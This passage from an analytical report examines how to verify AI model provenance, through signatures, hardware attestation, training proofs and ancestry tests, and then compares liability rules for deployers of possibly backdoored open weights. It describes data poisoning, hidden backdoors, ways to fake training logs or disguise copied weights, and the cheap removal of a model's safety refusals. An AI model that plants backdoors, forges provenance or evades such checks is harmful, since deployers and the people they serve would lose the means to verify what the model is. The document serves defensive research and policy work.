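A publisher can sign a model in minutes by computing a hash of every file and signing the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single weight makes the check fail. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a free tool for this in April 2025. The tool can use short-lived certificates tied to an email account and recorded in a public log, so small publishers don't have to guard a key for years.

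A signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. In a 2023 demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. Anyone who had insisted on EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the copy.

But a signature doesn't show who trained the model, what data they used, or whether it is safe. The unknown uploader could sign the firm's model, which would prove only that the same unknown person controlled the account. Attackers can also get a trusted company to sign something harmful. In 2019 hackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its network-management program. The following spring SolarWinds signed and released updates containing the hackers' backdoor, and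 about 18,000 customers installed them.

Fine-tuning, quantizing or merging a model creates a new file, which the old signature does not cover. Anyone who changes the model this way would therefore have to sign a further statement, for example that they trained the file with hash A on data with hash D and obtained the file with hash B. This chain of statements breaks at the first person who refuses to sign, and one dishonest signer can make it unreliable.

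### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can remove the need to trust the person who ran the training. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The processor hashes the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. If training happens in the protected area, the processor can certify that this program, given this data and these starting weights, produced these final weights.

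The certificate identifies the data only by its hash, so the data itself still needs checking. A second program could do this in the protected area, for example by comparing every picture with NCMEC's list and certifying the number of matches. A deployer could then reliably learn whether the data contains known abuse images without anybody viewing the pictures. The program would still miss unlisted images, as Thiel's search did.

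*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) found that confidential computing slowed most typical queries to a language model by less than 7%. Training a large model is harder to protect than running one because data constantly moves among thousands of chips. Confidential computing also cannot certify training after the fact. A developer that trained without it would have to train again, so it does not help with weights already in circulation.

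Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from current Intel server processors by tapping their memory. An attacker with a stolen key can forge certificates. A deployer should therefore trust a certificate from a guarded data centre more than one from an uploader's own machine.

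### Proofs that this data produced these weights

Training proofs try to establish the same fact without special chips. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that developers keep a log of training, with the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights. It is like keeping the bank statement as well as the closing balance. A verifier picks some stretches of the log, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next and checks that

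distance between repeated weights and recorded weights ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because graphics chips add numbers in varying orders, so two honest runs differ slightly in their rounding errors. It also makes cheating easier. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone with only the final weights could fabricate snapshots that passed verification, using less computation than real training. Thudi and colleagues showed the same year that one batch of data can sometimes change the weights almost exactly as another would. In such cases, a developer could replace a batch containing illegal images with a clean one in the log. Baluta and colleagues found in 2023 that such substitutions fail if the verifier demands an exact match, but that requires control over the rounding. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reproduced training exactly across different graphics chips, with models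 of up to 117 million parameters.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to make a training log harder to fake. The developer must commit to the data by publishing its hash, and must train on it in a random order that the developer could not choose. The verifier also tests snapshots of the model saved during training. A model temporarily performs unusually well on examples it has just been trained on, so if a snapshot doesn't do so on the data the log lists just before it, the log is probably false.

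This works better against large lies than small ones. If the developer tampered with m of n stretches and the verifier repeats k stretches at random, then

chance of repeating a tampered stretch ≈ 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

If a verifier repeats 30 of a training run's 1,000 stretches, chosen at random, it has a 96% chance of including at least one tampered stretch when 100 were tampered with, but only a 3% chance when one was. A few hundred undeclared documents, enough to plant a simple backdoor, could fit into a single stretch.

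The verifier in these schemes also needs the training data. Many developers would refuse to hand it over, and if it contained abuse images, the verifier would possess them too. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting a developer prove mathematically that it trained on the data it committed to, without revealing the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for an image classifier. Anyone could check the proof in 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. A run of 10,000 steps would need about 15 weeks of proving, for a model roughly one-thousandth the size of the text-generating models people download. Liao and colleagues (2025) handled much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which changes few weights.

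| Method | Model size tried | What the verifier sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of the log (Jia and colleagues) | Small image classifiers | Data, code and snapshots | Invented snapshots can pass |
| Committed data and memory tests (Choi and colleagues) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Data, code and snapshots | Small additions can escape |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million parameters | Only the proof | Very slow to produce |
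| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | Up to 13 billion parameters | Only the proof | Leaves the original model unexplained |

The last method suits the firm's problem well because the step nobody can account for is fine-tuning. The uploader could have proved that the firm's model was made by fine-tuning the original on a dataset with a certain hash and nothing else, but the firm would still need to know what was in the dataset.

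### Tests of ancestry

All the methods described so far depend on the developer's cooperation. Ancestry tests need only the models, and they check whether one model was derived from another, the question that arose with Cursor.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained separately. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small computing elements that start with random weights. Which unit ends up with which function depends on chance, so if two models were trained separately, matching up their most similar units gives a random order. If one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, unit 1 in one model still resembles unit 1 in the other, and so on down the layer. The test calculates how unlikely that agreement would be by chance.

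A test by Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the same design. It worked even when a developer had trained the copy on another 750 billion tokens, over a third of the original amount. It also confirmed that miqu, the model leaked from Mistral in 2024, descends from Meta's Llama 2. Someone could try to hide a copy by shuffling its units, so the researchers built a second test that first realigns the units. The second test also worked on pruned or partly retrained models. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) instead compares mathematical properties of the weights that shuffling doesn't change.

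In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) turned several such methods into a free tool. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes on a laptop. In their benchmark, it identified the correct parent for 13 of 13 models and made no false matches in 107 difficult comparisons. Given a list of candidate parents, it can also estimate the proportions of each parent in a merged model. For one merge whose author had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%.

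The benchmark is small. If the 107 comparisons were independent, a tool with a false-match rate of nearly 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false matches. At that rate, comparing a model with all 37 base models in the tool's database would produce about one false match on average. Bin Adil and Aamir designed the tool to abstain in doubtful cases, and they describe a positive result only as "statistically consistent" with derivation. They had seen a less cautious claim cause a dispute in 2025, when an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied copying, and people argued for days about how to interpret the correlation until someone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

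Cursor's customers couldn't have used these tests, because they didn't have the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to send prompts. It gives two models the same random text fragments, counts how often both choose the same next token, and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it reported were correct. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) instead searches for prompts that push a base model and its descendants towards the same unusual choice of words. This method was tested on five base models and around 700 suspect models.

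Nikolić and colleagues did not test models that developers had deliberately disguised, and heavy retraining like Cursor's could also weaken the signal. A result that is right nine times out of ten could help a claimant in a civil case, but would not be proof beyond reasonable doubt. Tests on weights also miss distillation. A model trained only on another's answers inherits none of its weights, so an American model distilled from a Chinese one, or the reverse, would appear unrelated.

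For the thirty-person firm, the most practical use of the test is to check the model card. If the card names one base model and the test strongly indicates another, the firm has caught the uploader in a false statement and would find it hard to claim it had no reason to suspect other problems.

### A true record of an unsafe model

An accurate and complete record can still describe a dangerous model. A developer that unknowingly scraped 250 poisoned web pages would list them truthfully among billions of others, and a perfect training proof would confirm that the model was trained on them. Bland product descriptions can pass a hidden trait to a model through subliminal learning, and they would look just as harmless in a bill of materials.

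Ancestry is an equally poor guide to behaviour. The House committees' report describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that refused roughly 95% of harmful requests before modifications costing an estimated $4,400, and 3% to 6% afterwards. An ancestry test would correctly identify both versions as the same family.

A deployer therefore also needs to test the model's behaviour, for example with backdoor scans, and records make those tests more useful. Someone who knows that a model was trained on text from a certain forum can look there for suspicious text, and after an incident an investigator with the training data can search it for the trigger. Records also show whether the model that was tested is the one that later caused harm.

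### How the law could use attestation

Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence to certain negligence claims after a data breach if they followed a recognised security framework. A similar safe harbour could protect a deployer that used signed weights from an identified supplier, checked the listed datasets against published warnings and ran suitable tests. The dataset checks and tests matter most, because if paperwork alone were enough, a company could qualify by filing an accurate record showing that its model was trained on the uncleaned LAION-5B.

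Since June 2022, American customs officers have presumed that any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, China, involved forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. Congress chose this rule because outsiders could not inspect the factories. Courts could likewise presume that weights without a provenance record contained the alleged defect. This would encourage companies to use documented models, but almost no existing model has verified training records, so the presumption would at first apply to nearly every model.

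Presumptions are harder to defend in criminal law. In 1988 Congress required producers of sexually explicit pictures to keep proof of the performers' ages, and told courts to presume that a performer was a minor if the records were missing. A federal court struck the scheme down the next year on free-speech grounds. In 1990 Congress dropped the presumption and made it a crime not to keep the records. The later version is a better model for AI because it punishes a company for a failure within its control and doesn't presume that the company knew what was in the data.

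A supplier could give a warranty that, for example, no known abuse images went into training. If that proved false, the buyer could usually claim for breach of contract without showing that the supplier knew or was careless. The risk would then lie with the party best able to check. Free weights normally come with no warranty, so buyers would have to pay for one, much as companies pay Red Hat for support and legal assurances on free Linux software. A warranty binds only the supplier and the buyer, so it would not compensate an injured customer of the buyer, and it is worth nothing if the supplier is bankrupt or anonymous.

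The House committees would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. A contractor would then have to sign a statement of which models it uses. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money is liable for up to three times the government's loss, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A contractor that signed without checking where its weights came from would therefore risk liability, whereas under many other rules a company is safest if it never asks. The ban would need a definition for mixed cases, such as a merge that takes a tenth of its weights from Qwen.

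Signed statements can also become a formality. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect them from software suppliers about their security practices. It withdrew the general requirement in January 2026 as too burdensome and left each agency to decide whether to collect them.

### China's filing system

In China, whether a company may offer a model already depends on the model's origin. Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, required a company building on someone else's foundation model to choose one that its developer had already filed. An April 2024 notice from the Administration also required applications built on a filed model to display the model's name and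 filing number. A Chinese product that used Kimi in this way would have been legally required to disclose that.

Under this rule, a deployer can check whether a model is filed by looking it up in a list, without having to judge the training data. A company that uses an unfiled model has broken the rule regardless of what it knew about the data.

The checks behind the filing are less demanding than they sound. TC260-003 required developers to inspect at least 4,000 training items by hand, with a 96% pass rate, and to run keyword filters or classifiers on at least 10% of the data, with a 98% pass rate. At the rate of suspected abuse images Thiel found in LAION-5B, a random sample of 4,000 would have a 0.2% chance of including one. The sampling is better suited to finding common problems, and much of the document's list of risks concerns political content. A national standard on this subject,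 GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, so companies preparing a filing now must use its text instead of the 2024 figures.

### What it would cost small developers

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, lists signatures or fingerprints among 15 measures for open models. It also says that filtering large training sets properly takes significant resources and expertise. A hobbyist who publishes a modified model for free has little reason to take on legal paperwork and might stop publishing. Large companies could absorb the cost, so a strict rule might leave deployers with fewer models and more dependent on a few suppliers.

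The burden depends heavily on the method. A developer that trains an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch and keeps 1,000 snapshots needs about 16 terabytes for the weights alone, and more for the other values required to repeat the training. A fine-tuner with 20,000 examples might need only 20 snapshots, which take up about a third of a terabyte. A verifier could repeat the whole fine-tuning run with no more computation than the original took. It is therefore reasonable to ask fine-tuners to keep a log that lets others repeat the run, but not to ask every developer for a zero-knowledge proof.

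Software could do much of the rest. A widely used library for LoRA already saves the name of the base model in a settings file, and the main merging tool records which models it combined and how. Hugging Face could add the hashes and sign the result at upload, with no work for the uploader. It could also check whether the stated origins are correct. Testing all 2.9 million models on the site at two minutes each would take 1,000 computers about four days, although the present tool would recognise only descendants of the 37 base models in its reference set.

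Uploaders could still lie about their data, and some would have good reasons to stay anonymous. A legislature could instead place the duty on commercial deployers. Hobbyists could keep publishing undocumented weights, but a company that wanted to sell a product built on them would have to obtain a record, do the checks itself or choose another model. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably recall an open model once people have copied it, which is a reason to create the record at upload, while the uploader still has the data.

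## Knowledge-based and harm-based liability compared on one example

A company will pay for a backdoor scan or a provenance record if it expects to lose more money without one. That loss depends on the liability rule, so a numerical example can show which rules give a company a reason to investigate its weights.

Suppose the thirty-person firm's model has a 2% chance of containing a hidden defect, such as the backdoor that doubles the load limits in ladder descriptions. Such a defect would injure customers and cause $5 million of harm. A scan costs $40,000 and finds 60% of these defects. If it finds one, the firm can discard the model and use another at no cost. These figures are hypothetical, and real detection rates vary greatly with the kind of backdoor.

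Without a scan, the expected harm is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 per firm. Out of 100 such firms with different models, about two would cause $5 million in harm each and the rest would cause none.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Fifteen years after his ruling on tugboat radios, he expressed reasonable care as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

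B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss it would cause. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

A scan removes only part of the danger, so a court should compare its cost with the harm it prevents:

harm prevented = 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000,000 = $60,000

This is more than $40,000, so reasonable care requires the scan. But that conclusion depends on the 2% estimate. If the chance of a defect were below 1.33%, the scan would cost more than the harm it prevented. At 1%, for example, it would prevent only $30,000 of harm. Nobody has measured how often downloaded weights contain backdoors, so a negligence case could depend on a number that neither side can prove.

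### Three rules, two outcomes

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, judges liability rules by adding what people spend on care to the expected harm that remains. By that measure, the best outcome here is for the firm to scan, at a total cost of $80,000.

| Rule | Does the firm scan? | Firm bears | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | No | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
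| Negligence | Yes | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

Under an actual-knowledge rule, a firm that hasn't scanned its model knows of no defect and owes nothing, so a scan would cost $40,000 and save it nothing. Even if the scan were free, a firm interested only in money would decline it if replacing the model cost anything, because a positive result would force it to give up a model it could otherwise keep selling without liability.

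Under negligence, a firm that scans owes no damages, even for the defects the scan misses. If it skips the scan, it expects to pay $60,000 for the defects the scan would have found. Under strict liability, it pays for all harm, so its expected cost is $100,000 without a scan and $80,000 with one.

Negligence and strict liability therefore lead the firm to take the same precaution, but Shavell points out that a court needs more information to apply negligence. Under strict liability, it needs to determine only the loss (and, in practice, its cause). Under negligence, it must also find out what the firm did, what a scan costs and how well it works.

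The rules also differ in how many firms enter the market. Suppose the service earns the firm $60,000 before these costs and is worth no more than that to anyone. Under negligence, the firm would spend $40,000 on the scan and keep $20,000, although the service costs society $80,000. A strictly liable firm would close the service. This example illustrates Shavell's 1980 argument for strict liability. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) adds that the excess activity under negligence matters more when more harm remains after proper care.

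### Paying to find out

A scan gives the firm information but repairs nothing, so it is valuable only if the results arrive while the firm can still change its decision. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed decisions to acquire such information. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report his conclusion that strict liability leads people to acquire the right amount of information, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

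If a court applying negligence considers only whether the firm acted reasonably on what it knew, a firm that never scanned may well pay nothing, as it would under the actual-knowledge rule. If the court also considers whether the firm should have looked, as the New York court did with Buick's wheel, skipping the scan is itself a breach.

More information is not always worth having, even for a strictly liable firm. Suppose that replacing the model costs $200,000 and that the scan wrongly flags 10% of clean models. The firm would then expect to spend $2,400 replacing flawed models and $19,600 replacing clean ones. Its total cost with the scan would be $102,000, so it would do better to skip the scan and accept the $100,000 risk. A second, more precise test of flagged models could make scanning worthwhile.

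### A weaker scan and a better record

If the scan found only 30% of defects, it would prevent $30,000 of harm for $40,000. No firm would buy it under any of the three rules, and society would be better off without it. The victims would bear the full $100,000 under negligence, and the firm would bear it under strict liability. When no search for defects is worth its cost, the choice between negligence and strict liability determines who pays for the harm but doesn't affect safety, as long as the firm stays in business.

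Suppose the 60% scan is available again, and the firm can also buy attested weights for an extra $50,000. Their documented history reduces the chance of a defect from 2% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls to $25,000 and the total cost to $75,000, which is $5,000 less than with the scan. A strictly liable firm would buy the attested weights without adding the scan, which would cost another $40,000 and prevent only $15,000 of expected harm.

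Under negligence, the firm would buy attested weights only if courts required them. A court applying the Hand formula should require them because they prevent $75,000 of harm for $50,000. But Shavell observes that courts leave some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, out of the standard because those kinds are hard to assess. A judge can easily find out whether a firm ran a well-known scanner, but not whether it chose the best-documented model it could afford. If the court accepted either precaution, the firm would buy the scan because it is $10,000 cheaper.

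A firm would therefore pay nothing extra for attested weights under the actual-knowledge rule, up to $40,000 under negligence if attestation could replace the scan, and up to $55,000 under strict liability. Attestation costs $50,000 in this example, so only a strictly liable firm would buy it without a specific legal requirement.

### Would the scan have found it?

A claimant suing for negligence normally has to prove that proper care would have prevented the harm. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, warns that this can be so hard to prove that it weakens the incentive to take care. If victims could prove it in only half the cases where it was true, a firm that skipped the scan would expect to pay $30,000 instead of $60,000, and skipping the scan would be cheaper than running it.

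The effect of a missed check is easier to test with weights than with barges. After an accident, an expert can run the scanner on the same file and see whether it finds the defect, if the firm kept the file and the old version of the scanner is still available. It is much harder to prove what an anonymous uploader would have answered if the firm had asked about the data.

If the file is gone, the court may have only the scanner's general detection rate. Suppose the scan finds 45% of defects, costs $40,000 and prevents $45,000 of harm. The firm should run it. But a victim who must show that the scan would more likely than not have found the defect will always lose, so the firm can skip the scan without being held liable. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, found that liability in proportion to the probability of causation works better than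 any other criterion. Under that rule, the firm would pay 45% of the harm in every case. It would expect to pay $45,000 if it skipped the scan, so it would run the scan.

Shavell's 2024 article proposes a simpler solution. A negligent party would be liable for any harm that would not have happened without its activity, even if care would not have prevented it. A firm that skipped the 45% scan would have to pay for every defect, an expected $100,000. This is a strong incentive, but it makes the firm pay for harm that a careful firm would have caused too.

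### A firm with $1 million

The calculations so far assume that the firm can pay $5 million. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. If the firm has only $1 million, skipping the scan exposes it to an expected loss of 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. Scanning would cost $40,000 and still leave an expected loss of $8,000, so strict liability no longer induces the firm to scan. On average, victims recover $20,000 of the $100,000 they lose.

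Shavell argued that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability, because taking care removes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. A firm with $1 million would skip the scan even under negligence, since its expected liability of $20,000 is less than the scan's $40,000 cost. But a firm with $2.5 million would behave as Shavell predicted. Under strict liability it would skip the scan, because its expected costs would be $60,000 with the scan and $50,000 without it. Under negligence it would scan, because doing so would lower its expected costs from $50,000 to $40,000.

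That advantage depends on making a negligent firm pay for every defect. If the firm pays only for defects the scan would have found, skipping the scan exposes it to just $30,000, so it skips the scan under negligence too. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) disputes the more general claim that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's ranking for precautions that cost money rather than effort. A bankrupt firm loses everything it has left, so money it spent on a scan comes partly out of its victims' compensation. Under strict liability, this makes the scan slightly cheaper for the firm. In the example, the effect is worth only $320, too little to change the result for most firms.

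When victims don't sue, the effect is similar to that of insolvency. Someone who falls off a ladder may never suspect the model that wrote the description. Even a wealthy, strictly liable firm would skip the scan if fewer than two thirds of victims claimed damages.

### Insurance

Liability insurance could compensate victims for losses that exceed the firm's assets. But the firm has little reason to buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. If the law required $5 million of cover, an insurer that could verify the scan would charge about $40,000 if the firm scanned and $100,000 if it didn't, ignoring overheads. The firm would then scan, because the premium and the scan together would cost $80,000 instead of $100,000.

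Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and weaken care if they can't. An insurer can easily check a dated scan report that contains the file's hash, but it will find it harder to tell whether engineers properly investigated suspicious results. Shavell also warns that such requirements may shut out parties with few assets. A small firm might be unable to afford $80,000 a year even if its service were worth far more than that to its clients.

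Insurance can also make ignorance attractive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that some people prefer not to learn about their risk even when the information is free, because they can insure at a price based on the average risk if they stay uninformed but may face a much higher cost if they find out. In their earlier work, this problem disappeared if insurers could not observe who was informed. They also cite evidence that insurance often shields the people who caused the harm from paying for it. Doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, and one study found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside company directors paid with their own money. Annual renewals restore some of the incentive to avoid harm, because a bad claims record raises the next premium.

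The thirty-person firm may struggle to find any cover. According to Jones Day (2026), the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced an optional exclusion this year for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Carrier Management (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. One of them applies to bodily injury, so it could remove cover for the ladder accident. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a broader exclusion by the insurer Berkley for professional and directors' liability policies, and predicts that customers' bargaining will influence how widely insurers use exclusions.

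*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government measures to build an AI insurance market. Other policies, such as cyber insurance, may still cover some losses. But if a law made cover compulsory while most insurers excluded the risk, it would in effect prohibit small firms from using these models.

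Shared weights make the risk harder to insure. In standard models of insurance, including Shavell's, accidents happen independently. An insurer covering 100 firms that had scanned 100 unrelated models would expect about one $5 million claim. If all 100 firms used the same weights, the insurer would most likely receive no claims, but would have a 0.8% chance of receiving 100, totalling $500 million. The average payout is the same, but the insurer would need far more capital.

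### Fairness to a firm that could not have known

The main moral objection to strict liability is that it makes a firm pay for something it could not have discovered. After a clean scan, the firm has done everything that reasonable care requires, but $40,000 of expected harm remains.

The injured customer could not have discovered the defect either, but the firm can spread the loss more easily. If it has 400 subscribers, it can cover the $40,000 by charging each of them $100 more, while an uninsured customer might face ruin. Shavell (1982) notes in *On Liability and Insurance* that insurance reduces this difference between the rules. Strict liability would do less to protect a customer who had good health and disability insurance.

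If liability expresses blame, a firm that ran every sensible test does not deserve it, but if liability is a cost of doing business, the firm has no more reason to complain about it than about any other expense. The second view is persuasive for compensation, but it can't justify a prison sentence or a criminal record, which express blame whatever the law's economic purpose.

### Deliberate ignorance

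Under the actual-knowledge rule, a firm still benefits from skipping the scan. The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't prevent this because it requires a high probability of a defect, and 2% is far below that.

Kierans and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where researchers found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A rule that requires a scan but sets no standard for its quality could have the same effect. Strict liability gives a solvent firm a reason to find out the truth, because the firm pays for any harm that results from what it overlooks.

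A legislature could reduce the problem without strict liability by keeping the actual-knowledge rule for punishment and separately fining firms that fail to scan. Any fine above $40,000 would lead firms to scan if the authorities caught every violator, but the fine would have to exceed $400,000 if they caught one in ten.

### Open weights

Suppose 100 firms use the same free weights and each saves $150,000 by not paying for a closed model. If the law makes these deployers strictly liable, each pays $40,000 for scanning and $40,000 for the remaining harm, and still comes out $70,000 ahead. The weights therefore stay on the market. But the firms together spend $4 million scanning the same file, when a single published scan costing $40,000 would have given them all the same information.

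Making the upstream developer strictly liable avoids that waste. The developer would scan once and be liable for $4 million of expected harm from the 100 deployers. However, a developer that gives its weights away collects none of the deployers' $15 million in savings, so it might withhold them even though releasing them would benefit society. This is the best economic argument against strict liability for open-weight developers. It applies less to a company that earns money from the release indirectly, for example by attracting customers to its cloud service.

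Deployer liability has another advantage for open weights, because it creates paying customers for the records and warranties that free copies lack.

### Harms without a clear price

All these calculations depend on the $5 million figure. If a court valued the same injuries at $2 million, the scan would prevent only $24,000 of measured harm, and neither negligence nor strict liability would create a sufficient reason to run it. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to estimate the harm in advance, but it still has to value the harm afterwards.

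Some harms have no obvious market price, such as the injury to a survivor whose abuse images were used in training, or discrimination that may harm each person only slightly but affect thousands. A legislature can set an amount for such harms, as Congress did when it let victims of abuse images claim $150,000 for each violation. The amount is somewhat arbitrary, but it lets the company calculate its potential liability.

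Very large harms cause a different problem, because a firm can lose no more than it owns. A one-in-100,000 chance of $50 billion in damage is an expected harm of $500,000, so a $40,000 scan that prevents most of it is worthwhile. Yet a firm with $1 million would expect to lose only $10 if it skipped the scan. Kierans and colleagues discuss the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do. For harms on this scale, a regulator has to require precautions before release, because no liability rule can deter a small firm with the threat of a loss it could not pay.

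### A presumption that diligence rebuts

Some rules, such as the UK's offence of possessing an abuse-image generator, combine a knowledge requirement with features of strict liability. Under one proposal, courts would presume that a deployer knew of a defect unless the deployer proved it had searched diligently.

In the original example, a firm that skipped the scan could not rebut the presumption, so it would expect to pay the full $100,000. A firm that scanned would pay $40,000 and owe nothing more. The presumption thus produces the same result as negligence, but with a larger penalty for not looking. The victim would not have to prove that the scan would have found the defect, and the firm would need to keep records. The larger penalty also induces the scan in some cases where other rules fail:

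| Rule | Assets above which the firm scans | Share of victims who must claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | About $3.3 million | Over two thirds |
| Negligence, covering only defects the scan would have found | About $3.3 million | Over two thirds |
| Presumption of knowledge, rebuttable by a scan | $2 million | Over 40% |

The same strength can lead firms to spend too much on testing. Suppose the only available scan finds 1% of defects and so prevents $1,000 of harm. If running it counted as diligence, a firm would spend $40,000 on it to avoid $100,000 of liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report a related result by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, that negligence can give people too much reason to acquire information because meeting the standard removes all liability. Courts could prevent this by applying the Hand formula to the search. A firm could then rebut the presumption by showing that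 no available test was worth its cost, and would not have to buy the scan.

Under the presumption, victims still bear the $40,000 of harm that a good scan misses. A legislature could make diligent firms pay half of it, which would raise the firm's cost to $60,000 and reduce the victims' share to $20,000. This compromise suits harms that insurance covers, but a discount for diligence can be too generous. If a firm paid full damages without scanning and half with it, the 30% scan would lower its cost from $100,000 to $75,000. The firm would then buy a $40,000 scan that prevents only $30,000 of harm.

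A presumption limited to worthwhile tests is most useful where victims cannot see what the deployer did. The search required to rebut it should include only steps the deployer can take itself, such as running a scan, keeping the file and checking published warnings.
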